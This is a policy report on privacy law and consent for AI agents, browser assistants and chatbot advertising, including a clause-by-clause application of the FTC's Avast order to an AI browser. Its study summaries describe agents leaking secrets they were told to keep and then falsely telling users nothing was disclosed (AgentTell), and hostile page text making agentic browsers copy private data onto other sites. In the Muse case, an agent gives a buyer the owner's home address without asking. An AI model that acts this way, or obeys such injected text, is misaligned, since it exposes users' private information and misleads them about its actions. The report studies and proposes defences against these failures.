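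Agents make this a much bigger problem because they read whole messages. Suppose Maria's sister emails her about a miscarriage, and Maria's agent summarises her inbox. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms the sender shares it.

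By this standard the summary is probably fine, because the news still goes to Maria for the reason her sister sent it. If the provider adds the miscarriage to an advertising profile of the sister, both the recipient and the terms of sharing have changed. Maria's consent can't justify that, because the information isn't about her.

American law gives the sister limited protection. A deception case would be difficult because the provider never promised her anything. An unfairness case would fit better, since she could not reasonably avoid a practice she didn't know about, but the FTC would still have to show a substantial injury. The provider could ask for her consent, but it would have to ask everyone who writes to Maria, and each request would reveal that Maria uses an agent.

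### What AI products let people refuse

In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues searched the public documentation of 30 AI assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies. They found 788 controls, meaning settings or actions that stop or limit something the product does. An AI model retrieved the pages, and the researchers checked them by hand. The denominators in the table vary because some controls don't apply to every product.

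| Control | Products that document it |
|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 |
| Limit which apps, sites, files or networks the agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Require approval before the agent acts | 19 of 28 |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 |
| Opt out of sale or sharing for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Stop proactive suggestions and background activity | 8 of 24 |
| Opt out of analytics and product improvement | 7 of 29 |
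| Limit the capture of screens and activity | 4 of 18 |
| Block review by the company's staff or contractors | 6 of 30 |

People can generally limit where an agent goes more easily than they can limit what the company does with what the agent reads. The study can't show whether the controls work, and it may have missed some that appear only after a user logs in. A missing opt-out from advertising doesn't prove that a company sells data, since a company that doesn't sell data has less need to offer one.

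Only 40% of the controls came with a statement of their default setting. Someone who doesn't know whether training is on can't be said to have agreed to it. Some controls also do less than their names imply. Claude keeps incognito chats for 30 days, and Gemini keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. A Gemini user who submits feedback also sends Google the last 24 hours of their chats, even with the activity setting turned off.

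The right control can be hard to find even when a service has many. Kochar and colleagues counted 48 controls for ChatGPT. But in *Good Luck Opting Out*, a study for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Kraczon and Sherman (2026) could not find a way to opt out of OpenAI's sale or sharing of data without logging in. The form they found was only for removing personal information from ChatGPT's responses.

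Kraczon and Sherman examined the opt-out processes of 38 companies, mostly data brokers and large technology firms. The five entries for AI developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. None had a clear homepage link to an opt-out, and all but Anthropic required people to log in. Anthropic had no form and told people to change their settings, reject cookies and use a browser signal.

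EPIC campaigns for stronger privacy laws, and some of its criteria, such as "confusing language", depend on the reviewers' judgment. Kraczon and Sherman stopped just before submitting each request, so they don't know whether the companies would have honoured it. But their finding about logins is easy to check. Having to log in is especially bad for people like Maria's sister, who may have to open an account with an AI company, and accept its terms, just to look for a way to object.

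### Passing a preference from agent to agent

Consent becomes harder to enforce when one agent hands work to another. If a user asks an assistant to book a trip, the assistant may pass their name and dates to a travel agency's software, which passes them to a hotel's, though the user knows only the company that provides the assistant.

Kochar and colleagues examined the two most common protocols, or shared technical standards, that agents use to communicate. Neither has a field for a user's privacy preferences. Of the 22 companies they looked at, 16 use the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, in their own products. Five use the Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to one another.

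The researchers therefore put a preference in a general-purpose field and built eight prototypes to test it. In one, a user asks an assistant for help planning a trip to Japan. The assistant passes the request to a search agent, which passes its results to another agent that writes the itinerary. Every message carries the user's preference. When it is set, the server doesn't save the trip to the user's profile, log the interaction or read the user's history, and the user gets the same itinerary. In another prototype, six months after a user signs up for an assistant, the platform adds a tool that sends email and one that tracks behaviour. Both stay off until the user approves them.

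These experiments show that companies can respect a preference with very little loss to the user, but not that they will, because the researchers wrote the software on both sides. In a third prototype, an agent researched a phone across eight publishers' websites. Publishers that honoured the preference stopped logging the queries, but the agent's own provider kept logging every query, almost as before. If any agent in a chain doesn't pass the preference on, the companies after it can't know what the user wanted.

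Earlier browser signals suggest that legal backing matters more than the technology. Do Not Track let people ask websites not to track them, but it failed because companies could ignore it. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, has done better. California and some other states require companies to honour it, and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought cases over it. A signal for agents would presumably need similar legal backing.

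### The UK regulator's doubts about consent

British data protection law covers anyone whose personal data a company processes, even if they aren't its customer. It is also stricter about "special category" data, such as information about health or religion. A company needs a specific legal basis to use such data, and explicit consent is a common one.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published its early views on agents on 8 January 2026, according to Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026). It insisted that existing law applies to agents. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* reports that the ICO thinks explicit consent may be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice, such as being able to use the agent without giving it special category data. Where consent won't work,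 the ICO recommends technical limits on what the agent can infer or use.

That condition is hard for a full-access agent to meet. A user could block their hospital's website, but the agent would still see the hospital's letters in their email. A provider might do better to let the agent read such a letter to do its task, but use technical controls to prevent it from storing a conclusion about the user's health.

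The regulator has since paid closer attention to agents. In October it announced that ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data. It also opened a six-week call for evidence. "The fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," said Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents*). In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising and AI agents, included both meaningful user choice and proportionate use of personal information among its expectations, so the regulator doesn't seem to think that choice is enough by itself. It is still developing its code of practice on AI.

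### Better consent or limits that nobody can waive

Some people conclude that companies should ask users better questions. An agent could ask for access to each task or site when it needs it, and let the user withdraw permission later. Another of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes books a weekend trip in six steps. Under the platform's default settings, four steps went ahead without the user's approval. When the user's preferences applied instead, the agent had to ask before doing anything the user hadn't explicitly allowed, such as buying a non-refundable ticket or sending passport details.

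This approach lets people make different choices. Some of Sears's customers might have been happy to share their browsing for $10 if they had understood the offer. Mufarrige, the FTC's consumer protection director, goes further and sees no privacy harm when people have clearly accepted a company's terms and the company keeps to them.

But frequent requests soon become a nuisance, as cookie banners did. A full-access agent could also click "I agree" for its user, which Kochar and colleagues think agents should not be allowed to do. Withdrawing consent also has limits. Sears reserved the right to keep using data it had collected before someone left, and a provider that has already trained a model on someone's email can't easily undo that training.

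The alternative is to restrict what companies may do with the data regardless of what users agree to. Kraczon and Sherman want laws that let companies collect, use and transfer only what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a product the person requested. Much of what an agent reads is arguably necessary for the product to work, so these laws would mostly restrict uses such as advertising.

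Kochar and colleagues propose an intermediate rule that would limit data to the user's task by default. A company could depart from that default only with proof that the person understood the important terms. A provider might ask, "Will we receive the text of your bank statements?" and refuse to turn on the feature if the user answers wrongly. Many people who installed Sears's software would probably have failed such a test. It seems a better safeguard than a longer disclosure, and it would still let informed people accept an unusual deal.

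None of these forms of consent helps Maria's sister, because all the preferences in Kochar and colleagues' scheme belong to the user. This is the strongest argument for limits that users can't waive. A law could let an agent read other people's messages to help its user, but forbid the provider from building profiles of the senders or selling what they wrote. Mufarrige's argument isn't an objection to such a law, because the senders haven't agreed to anything.

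A total ban on other uses would be harder to justify, because it would also stop adults from knowingly selling their own data. But a person's data usually include other people's. Someone who agrees to let a provider train a model on a year of their screens also hands over messages from friends and colleagues, and the provider would have to remove those before relying on the user's consent.

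## Is the main risk the sale of data, or what the agent does with it?

Limits that users can't waive must still specify what they restrict. The FTC's orders against location brokers mostly restrict sale, which makes sense because those companies' business is selling records. An AI agent can harm its user in other ways. Its maker may build a profile of the user, the agent may reveal on one website what it read on another, or the agent may do something the user didn't want.

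On 1 October 2026, MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes tests for AI systems, published a draft list of 25 privacy risks from agents. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the view of the consortium's working group that the risk moves "from what a model knows to what it does". But the list doesn't measure how often each risk occurs.

Regulators could ban the sale of data or particular uses of it. They could also impose a security duty, which requires reasonable protection against intruders and leaks. Finally, they could write design rules for how the product works, such as when an agent must ask before acting.

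### Extensions that sell people's AI conversations

The clearest example so far of trade in AI conversations involves browser extensions, not AI companies. Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with over six million Chrome users, promised privacy and security. Koi, a security company, found that a version released on 9 July 2025 copied people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI services. When someone opened one of these sites, the extension added a script that read the traffic between the browser and the AI company. The extension then sent the prompts and answers to Urban VPN's servers. The copying continued when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by removing the extension.

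Koi found the same code in other products from the same publisher, including an ad blocker. Together the products had over eight million users, some of whom may never have used an AI chatbot.

Urban VPN's operator is affiliated with BiScience, a data broker. The operator acknowledged in its privacy policy that it disclosed AI prompts "for marketing analytics purposes" and that BiScience received raw browsing data for commercial use. But in the extension's Chrome store listing, the operator declared that it did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses. The extension even had an "AI protection" feature that warned people before they shared personal details with a chatbot.

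This is very close to what Avast did, and under the FTC's reasoning in the Sears case, disclosing it in the fine print would not be enough. Koi sells software that detects such extensions, so it has an interest in alarming people, but its strongest evidence is the publisher's own privacy policy.

This material apparently has buyers. SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages* describes a report by Lee Dryburgh, an AI expert, on a database of captured conversations that customers pay to search. The database replaces users' names with codes but keeps the full text, which often includes names, birth dates and medical details. Jumpshot's data had the same weakness, because one identifying row could expose all the others.

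A ban on sale would apply to Urban VPN if it covered everyone who collects conversations, not only AI companies or registered brokers. Similarweb, a web analytics company, is a harder case. According to The Hacker News (2026), its extension has a million users and gained the ability to monitor AI conversations in May 2025. On 1 January 2026, the company added a full pop-up that explicitly described the collection. If people read the pop-up and agree, a rule based on affirmative express consent probably allows the collection, so only a ban that users can't waive would stop it.

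Extension stores have not solved the problem. Google's rules forbid developers to sell user data to data brokers, yet Urban VPN Proxy had a "Featured" badge, which requires a review by Google. *PromptSnatcher Ad Blocker Extensions Steal AI Chats From ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (Cyber Security News, August 2026) reported that two more ad blockers, with about 90,000 users, had secretly recorded AI conversations.

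### How OpenAI uses conversations for advertising

There is no comparable evidence that a major AI company sells its users' conversations. OpenAI earns advertising money from conversations without selling them. It began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company chooses adverts based partly on the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, on past chats and memory. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. OpenAI promises never to sell users' data to advertisers and doesn't show adverts near conversations about health or politics.

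OpenAI changed its US privacy policy on 30 April and disclosed for the first time that advertisers may send it data on people's purchases (PPC Land, 2026). Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about running shoes, sees an advert and buys a pair. The shop can tell OpenAI about the purchase, and OpenAI learns that the advert worked. OpenAI hasn't sold any data about this person, but it now knows more about them and can charge advertisers more. Its reported target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026 gives it a strong incentive to collect this data.

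The April policy also added "marketing partners" to the companies that receive personal data. OpenAI says it uses these partners to advertise its own products on other companies' sites. It gives them cookie IDs, IP addresses, scrambled email addresses or phone numbers, and facts such as whether someone signed up for the free plan, but not conversations or uploaded files.

The scrambling, called hashing, always turns the same address into the same string, so a social network can hash its own members' addresses and look for matches. Hashing therefore hides an address from strangers but not from a company that already has it. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* found that this marketing setting was on by default for free users.

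In the May version of its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI says it doesn't "sell" personal data but acknowledges that some state laws treat the data sharing described there as targeted advertising. A ban that covered only sales for money might therefore miss this sharing.

It isn't clear how far any of this applies to what an agent reads. OpenAI counts data from connected services as user content, and its adverts can draw on past chats. A hospital letter that ChatGPT summarised in March might therefore influence an advert in April. OpenAI's rule about sensitive topics restricts where adverts appear, not which facts are used to choose them. But OpenAI also promises in its privacy policy not to process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. That promise may rule out using the letter, and the FTC could enforce it like any other. Without such a promise, only a ban on use would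 clearly prevent this kind of advertising.

### Conversations that reach trackers by accident

Some chatbot companies also send conversations to advertising and analytics firms, perhaps without intending to. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026, including 17 for education, health or legal advice. It found that 21 leaked conversation titles to outside trackers and nine leaked the user's exact words.

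Conversations usually leak through page titles. A chatbot writes a short title for each conversation, such as "Immigration status question", and displays it as the title of the web page. Tracking scripts routinely collect page titles because on a shopping site the title names the product. Among the general-purpose chatbots, 11 of the 13 that leaked conversations also sent trackers the user's email address.

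In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) entered "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and found that 17 shared some information with an outside company. Three sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, which records visits so that a website's owner can replay them. Private chat modes reduced the tracking substantially.

Gemini and Meta AI were among the three chatbots that contacted no outside companies, but Gemini sent its page title to Google Analytics, which Google owns. A rule against selling or sharing data would therefore affect small chatbot companies more than those with their own advertising business.

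A ban on disclosure would cover these leaks, and a security duty might too, but the easiest remedy is a design rule. A chatbot could give every conversation page the same generic title and keep recording tools off pages where people type. Users have filed class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity over trackers, so courts may consider whether existing law requires such precautions.

### What ten browser assistants collected in 2025

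In these cases the conversation reached an outside company, but an agent's maker can also build a detailed profile from pages that never leave its own servers. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of the most popular AI assistant extensions for Chrome.

The researchers tested each assistant on 20 websites, making 200 tests in total. Ten sites were public, such as CNN and Wikipedia, and ten were private, such as Gmail, a university health portal and the US tax authority's website. On each site, they asked the assistant to summarise the page and then to answer a question about it. A program between the laptop and the internet recorded what the assistant sent.

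Several assistants sent whole pages, including email threads, medical records and students' grades, to their makers' servers. Merlin also sent what people typed into forms, including a Social Security number entered on the tax authority's site. Harpa collected full pages on all 20 sites although its Chrome store entry claimed that it did not collect user data, which looks like ordinary deception.

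Vekaria and colleagues also call the collection of medical records a clear violation of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. This seems doubtful, because HIPAA generally applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, not to software that a patient chooses to install.

The ten assistants sent data when someone used them, though some responded automatically to web searches. They did not record ordinary scrolling and clicking in the background. Two had safer designs. Perplexity sent only the page's address and fetched the page from its own server, so it couldn't see anything behind the user's login. Wiseone asked for consent on each new website.

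The researchers then tested profiling with an invented user, a rich young man from southern California who liked horses. They revealed these facts through searches, browsing or page summaries, and asked each assistant about him. After the searches, four assistants gave answers that matched all five facts, and suggested activities to suit him even in a new tab.

The evidence that assistants profiled people from browsing alone is weaker. Two assistants had already guessed his age and interests correctly before the researchers revealed anything. Compared with that baseline, browsing changed the answers about individual facts for only two of the ten assistants. But the researchers couldn't see what the companies stored, so a profile might exist without appearing in an answer.

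No published study seems to have repeated this audit, so the results may not describe the same extensions today. Large AI companies also now offer their own agents. OpenAI's software asks before using each new site, much like Wiseone's design. But building a profile from browsing has become an advertised feature. ChatGPT Atlas kept "browser memories", and one of OpenAI's examples recorded that the user regularly visited two specialist tea shops. That memory could help the user find a page again, but an advertiser could also use it to target them as a tea drinker.

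A ban on sale would not stop a company from using an agent's memory of a user to select adverts or prices, as long as the company kept the profile itself. A ban on specific uses, which the Kochava order lacks, could prevent that while still allowing the memory to help the user. Design rules would apply earlier, by limiting what data reaches the server. An assistant with Perplexity's design can't answer a question about someone's email, but any assistant could be built not to read Social Security numbers from forms.

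### Revealing on one website what the agent read on another

An agent can also expose information that its maker doesn't want to sell or exploit. Suppose someone asks an agent to look up their role in a trade union and tells it to keep this private. Later they ask it to register them for a community event. The registration page has separate buttons for members of several organisations, including the union, and one for individuals. If the agent clicks the union's button, it reveals to the site's operator that this person is probably a member.

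This example comes from *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). *AgentTell* tested six AI models across 9,760 sessions, using 100 such tasks built around 20 kinds of secret, including occupation, subscription plan and religious affiliation. In each task, the agent learned a secret on one website and then visited another, where one option matched the secret and a general option worked just as well. The user had told the agent not to tell any website about their other accounts or personal details.

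An agent could pick the matching option by luck, so the researchers also ran "cold" sessions, in which it visited only the second website. They scored each task by subtracting the cold rate from the rate after the agent had learned the secret:

Leakage score = 100 × (matching rate with the secret − matching rate without it)

Agents that knew the secret chose the matching option in 61.1% of sessions. The models' average scores ranged from 53.4 to 65.7, so luck explains very little of the result. In 18.1% of sessions, an agent wrote in its notes that it would not share the secret, but it still revealed it in 56.7% of those.

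In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent then told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. These were roughly one in five of all sessions in which it knew a secret. The user would have no reason to complain, and a regulator who relied on the agent's report would have no reason to investigate.

The results varied widely by type of secret. Agents rarely revealed which bank or healthcare provider someone used, with average scores below 3, but often revealed a person's occupation or subscription plan. They were also more likely to leak a secret they had needed for the first task. The average score was 70.7 when they had needed the secret and 32.0 when they hadn't, probably because needing it made them much more likely to write it in their notes.

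The websites were simple and artificial, and each offered options that matched the secret more neatly than most real websites would. Some leaks may also be what a user would want. Someone on a Plus plan who asks for help probably prefers the Plus guide, even if choosing it reveals their plan to the website. But no user would want the agent to reveal their union membership, especially after asking it to keep that private.

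*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a more direct kind of leak. The same-origin policy in browsers stops code on one website from reading data on another, so a forum can't read your bank balance from another tab. An agent can get around this rule because it remembers the bank's page when it writes on the forum.

The researchers tested five agentic browsers by pairing ten types of private page, such as email and banking, with five types of page where the agent might post something. In most tests, the second page contained hostile text designed to make the agent reveal what it had read on the first. ChatGPT Atlas, which was still available at the time, revealed it in 99 of 150 runs (66%), including 29 of 30 on pages imitating Google Forms and 12 of 30 on pages imitating GitHub. Atlas had only three runs for each pair of pages, so the overall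 figure is more reliable than the result for any single pair.

Wang and colleagues found no violations when they removed the hostile text and the agent visited the two pages separately. This need not contradict *AgentTell*, because Wang's team counted a violation only if the agent wrote the exact private data on the second page, and so would have missed a revealing click. They did find violations without an attack when one page was embedded inside another. When a user asked the agent to summarize the whole page and put the summary in a text box, it copied the embedded private data every time.

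A ban on sale or use would not cover these leaks, because the agent's maker gains nothing from them. A security duty fits the attacks well. The FTC has long required security programmes, and a company that knew about these attacks and ignored them would have a poor defence. The duty fits the case in *AgentTell* less well, since nobody attacked the agent and the websites worked normally.

Design rules look more promising. Wang and colleagues built a system that labels information with the website it came from and asks the user before the agent writes it on another site. Violations fell to zero in their tests, and the browser ran about 2% to 6% slower. The system checks only what an agent writes, so it probably wouldn't catch the click on the union's button.

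Checking a form just before the agent submits it can also help. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often filled gaps in forms with information from files or accounts that the user hadn't authorised for the task. When told to use only authorised sources, the agents completed only 30% of tasks and still disclosed too much in 77% of those. A separate check that removed unauthorised information before submission eliminated over 96% of these disclosures without further reducing the completion rate. This suggests that requiring such a check would protect people better than requiring companies to instruct their agents to be careful.

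### The buyer at Matt Robb's house

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's Muse sell his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips reports that Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address without telling him. The buyer arrived late at night, and Muse messaged "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

Robb had earlier given Muse "always allow" permission for his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He assumed it would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address. With another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum price. Meta acknowledged that error. Robb and the buyer made amends, but he pointed out that a stranger's visit could have been much worse for someone more vulnerable.

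The FTC's location orders would have helped little even if they had covered Meta. Muse sold no data, and disclosing the address arguably falls within the exception for a service the consumer directly requested, because a buyer needs an address to collect a keyboard. A ban on use would fail for the same reason. A security duty wouldn't apply either, because nobody broke into anything and Muse had permission to read the address.

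A design rule could have prevented the visit by requiring Muse to ask before giving out a home address, even if it already had general permission. Robb wanted to avoid bargaining, and Muse would still have handled most of it if it had asked one question at the end of a sale. Frequent prompts annoy people, so such a rule should cover only actions that are hard to undo, such as giving a stranger an address.

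### Which rules reach which harms

| Harm | Ban on sale | Ban on use | Security duty | Design rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extension sells AI conversations | Yes, if it covers the extension's maker | Only if it also covers the buyer's uses | No | Partly, through limits on what extensions can read |
| An AI company chooses adverts from conversations | No | Yes | No | Partly, by keeping advertising systems separate |
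| Trackers collect conversation titles | Only if it also covers free sharing | Partly | Probably | Yes |
| An assistant's maker profiles its users | No | Yes, for the purposes it lists | No | Partly, by limiting collection |
| Hostile text makes an agent reveal data | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent's choices reveal a secret | No | No | Doubtful | Partly |
| An agent gives out an address too freely | No | No | No | Yes |

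The number of rows doesn't measure how much harm each route causes. Extensions took conversations from real people, possibly millions of them. The leakage rates come from laboratory tests, and the Muse case is one person's experience. On current evidence, sale has probably affected the most people, and it would be a mistake to drop bans on sale because agents have created newer problems.

The sellers in the documented cases were mostly makers of VPNs and ad blockers. For companies that make agents, product failures and advertising look like more immediate risks than the sale of a feed of users' screens. OpenAI has promised not to sell data, but it can profit from conversations without breaking that promise.

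Design rules cover the most harms in the table, but they are the hardest to get from the FTC. The agency can put detailed requirements in an order, as it did with Upromise's consent screens, but it first needs a violation. In Robb's case, both deception and unfairness would be hard to prove, because Meta warns that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions" and Robb could have refused the permission.

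A detailed rule might also become outdated quickly. For example, a check on what agents write already misses what they reveal by clicking. Regulators could instead require companies to test for leaks and publish the results. MLCommons plans to turn its draft into tests in 2027, although a company could train its agent to pass a known test without making it much safer in other situations.

Bans on selling data would still help after an agent leaks something. An event website that learns of someone's union membership from an agent's click can sell that fact to a data broker, and a ban that covered the website would at least keep it from spreading further.

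## The Avast order applied clause by clause to an AI browser

The FTC wrote the Avast order for antivirus software and browser extensions, but Avast's parent company, Gen Digital, now also makes an AI browser called Norton Neo. Neo is therefore a convenient test of how the order's terms would apply to an agent that can see all of a user's activity. No one has alleged that Neo has violated the order, and the sales and misuses described below are hypothetical. The suggested changes to the order are this report's own, and neither the FTC nor Gen has proposed them.

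### What Gen says about Neo

Gen Digital's *Norton Neo, The World's First Safe AI-Native Browser* (2025) announced the browser's free worldwide release on 2 December 2025. Neo summarises articles, suggests calendar reminders and groups open tabs by topic without waiting for a request. According to Norton, the Gen brand that offers it, Neo also learns a person's interests, projects and favourite websites. Users can see, edit or delete what it has learned, or turn the memory off.

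In May 2026 Gen gave Neo's users early access to an agentic assistant, an "always-on helper for managing online activities". Gen Digital's *Norton Neo Raises the Bar on Security and Privacy* (2026) says that Neo stores all chats on the user's device by default. Outside AI providers process queries, but Gen says its contracts bar them from keeping the data or training on it, and that they don't receive the user's IP address or location.

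In *Frequently Asked*, a page from Neo's test phase, Norton promised not to sell browsing data, track browsing history for advertising, or use people's browsing to train other companies' models. It added, "We don't train internal models at this point either."

Gen's group-wide policy is looser. Gen Digital's *General Privacy Notice* (2026) says the company doesn't sell personal data but does "share" some, as California law defines the term, for targeted advertising, and may draw inferences to build user profiles. The notice covers products from antivirus software to financial services, so it doesn't show that Gen does any of this with Neo's data.

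### Whom the order binds, and for how long

The FTC made the order final on 26 June 2024 without changing the proposed text, according to the law firm Hunton. It lasts until June 2044, and a federal court complaint alleging a violation would generally restart the 20 years.

The FTC's *Decision* binds Avast Limited, Avast Software, Jumpshot, and their successors and assigns, meaning companies that take over their business or obligations. It doesn't name Gen, Avast's parent company. In the June 2026 annual compliance certification, Li (2026), Gen's deputy general counsel, signed "as parent to" the two Avast companies and vouched only for the companies under order, not for Gen. A parent company doesn't ordinarily become a successor just by owning a subsidiary, but Gen probably would if it merged Avast into itself.

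Neo therefore seems to be outside the order. The privacy contacts in Norton's *Products Privacy Notice* are Gen Digital Inc. and an Irish Norton company, not an Avast company, but a privacy contact doesn't establish who runs the browser. Gen and Avast Software also share an office address in Prague, so Avast employees may work on Norton products.

The brand matters as well. An "Avast Product" is anything the Avast companies or their subsidiaries offered as of 12 September 2022, the day the merger with Norton's parent closed, plus anything they have since offered under the Avast or Jumpshot name. The same browser could therefore face three different rules on selling browsing data for advertising:

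- If an Avast company offered it under the Avast name, the company could not sell the data at all. WilmerHale also reads this ban as applying even when users consent.
- If an Avast company offered it under the Norton name, the company could sell the data with affirmative express consent.
- If another Gen company offered it under the Norton name, the order would not apply, although Section 5 and state laws still would.

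Users would lose just as much privacy in each case. But if Gen is outside the order, it counts as a "Third Party" under the order's definitions, unless it acts only as Avast's service provider or meets another exception. Avast then couldn't give its users' browsing data to Norton for advertising that the order restricts. If Gen tells a regulator asking about Neo that it is separate from Avast, it could hardly claim to be part of Avast to get that data.

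A redrafted order could cover any browser or agent offered by an affiliate that uses the sanctioned company's data, software or staff. But Gen might then keep Avast's engineers away from Norton products to avoid the order, and both brands could lose shared work on detecting threats. Covering every affiliate automatically would be simpler, but it would burden businesses that had no part in the misconduct and discourage companies from buying a troubled competitor and reforming it.

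### What the sales ban would cover

If the order applied to Neo in full, its central ban would protect "Browsing Information", which the order defines as the addresses of pages and background resources, search queries, form values, and the values of other companies' cookies. The ban would cover these data only when they relate to someone's use of the web.

Form values in this definition include what people type into a web page, so it may cover even a message written in webmail. Neo also combines search and AI chat in one feature, so a question such as "Is this lump serious?" could count as a search query even if the user meant it for the assistant.

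But the list doesn't include the text of pages, screenshots, files or other programs on the computer. If someone opens a letter from an oncologist, the order protects the letter's web address but not its contents.

The order partly covers inferences, because it also bans the sale of information products and models derived from browsing information. If Neo stored a memory that a user was planning to adopt a child, the company couldn't sell that memory for advertising if it came from the user's visits to three adoption agencies' websites, but it probably could if the memory came from a document. An inspector might not be able to tell from the memory which source it came from.

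The simplest fix is to extend the definition to page contents, messages, files, screenshots, prompts and anything inferred from them. Users would lose very little if the sales clause used this wider definition, because an agent can summarise a page or book a flight without selling any of that data for advertising. But the wider definition should not be used in a general rule requiring consent for every use, because Neo would then have to ask before grouping someone's tabs.

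The order lets the company sell browsing information from products without the Avast name if users consent. The company must identify the information it will sell and every purpose, including the buyers' purposes. A user could give informed consent to the sale of web addresses on those terms. But if the definition of browsing information also covered messages, the user would be consenting to the sale of what friends and relatives had written. A redraft could bar the sale of other people's messages even with the user's consent. Filtering them out reliably would be hard, so in practice companies might have to stop selling message text altogether.

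### The maker's own adverts and prices

The order requires Avast to get consent before using browsing information for "Advertising Purposes", even if it sells no data. But the definition has large exceptions. Avast doesn't need consent to market its own products, or products it markets jointly with another company. Contextual adverts are also exempt if Avast uses the data only briefly, doesn't disclose it to a third party and doesn't build a profile from it.

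The maker of an AI browser could use those exceptions heavily. It could infer from someone's reading that they were worried about identity theft, then offer them its own identity protection at a higher price. It could also sell insurance with a partner under both companies' names and choose customers based on what their agent had read.

Adverts for other companies' products in the browser's own chat panel are harder to classify. The definition covers advertising "on, by, or through" third parties' websites, apps or services, and the browser's maker could argue that its panel is none of these. The FTC could reply that the exception for contextual adverts would be largely unnecessary if the definition already excluded adverts on the company's own service. That argument is good, but an order that settled the matter would be better.

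A redraft could forbid the maker from choosing, ranking or pricing products based on what the agent reads, except to carry out the user's request. The main drawback is that this would also block helpful offers. Gen gives the example of suggesting a VPN, a service that encrypts internet traffic, when it detects a possible privacy threat on a website. Because that message is both a warning and an advert, an exception for security warnings would allow it, as long as the company gave the same warning to everyone facing the threat and didn't base the price on how frightened the user seemed.

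### Training and outside model providers

No clause stops Avast from training its own models on browsing information. The order bans disclosing models for advertising if they are derived from that information, but a company could keep such a model for its own use without breaking this ban.

In OpenAI's former browser, people who had agreed to help improve the company's models had a separate setting for whether the content they browsed could be used in training, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*. A better clause in an order could require a setting like this and make it off by default.

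The provider would then have less data to improve its assistant, particularly on private pages that don't appear in public datasets. A complete ban could also make users less safe. Norton's email scanner, for example, uses suspicious messages to update its scam detection models. It stores the raw messages for 30 days and then removes personal identifiers. The clause should allow training for fraud and security detection, but only if the company removes identifiers and doesn't reuse the model for advertising.

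The order doesn't treat a service provider, which could be an outside model provider, as a third party if it uses the data only at Avast's direction, passes them on only to a subcontractor under the same terms, and has no other purpose for them. The contracts Gen describes for Neo seem designed to keep AI providers within similar limits. A provider that trained its own models on Neo's queries would be a third party, but sending it the queries would violate the sales ban only if the purpose was advertising.

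The privacy programme would offer some protection, because it requires Avast to choose service providers that can safeguard the data and to put suitable safeguards in their contracts. A redraft could also explicitly ban the provider from training on the data, require it to delete the data quickly, and make the browser's maker test whether it does. Some model companies keep prompts for a while to detect misuse, so a strict deletion deadline could leave the maker with fewer models to choose from or make harmful requests harder to catch.

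### Promises about what the browser does

The clause on misrepresentation would fit an AI browser best. It bars the company from misrepresenting why it collects "Covered Information", how far it anonymises it, or how it uses, discloses and protects it. Covered Information means information from or about a person or their device, so the clause would apply to page text, screenshots and memories as well as web addresses.

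Under such an order, Gen could face a penalty if its statements about AI providers, or its statement that Neo stores chats locally by default, were false. If a provider kept queries for a month despite a contract forbidding it, the FTC could argue that Gen's claim was false, because Gen says its safeguards "prevent" retention, not merely that its contracts forbid it.

Informal statements would matter too. CyberShack's *Norton Neo provides free safe and secure AI web browsing* quotes Norton engineer Dean Williams as saying that everything Neo touches or creates for the user "is run and stored locally on the device". He also called Neo "on-device or hybrid AI", which fits Norton's explanation that some features work in the cloud with permission. An assessor would want to know whether an ordinary user who read the first statement would understand the second.

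The clause doesn't restrict a company that changes its promise before it changes its conduct. "We don't train internal models at this point" could be true today and still allow training next year. A redraft could hold old data to the promise that applied when the company collected it, unless the user agreed otherwise. Gen's general notice already says that material changes apply only "on a go-forward basis", so this might change little for Gen. A company with years of stored screenshots would lose more, because it couldn't use them to build a feature it hadn't thought of when it collected them.

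### Deleting data and telling users

The deletion clause covers Jumpshot's old data, so an AI browser would have nothing to delete under it. If the FTC put the same clause in an order against a browser company that had sold records of page visits through a subsidiary, the company might be able to keep its assistant's memories and any model developed outside the subsidiary.

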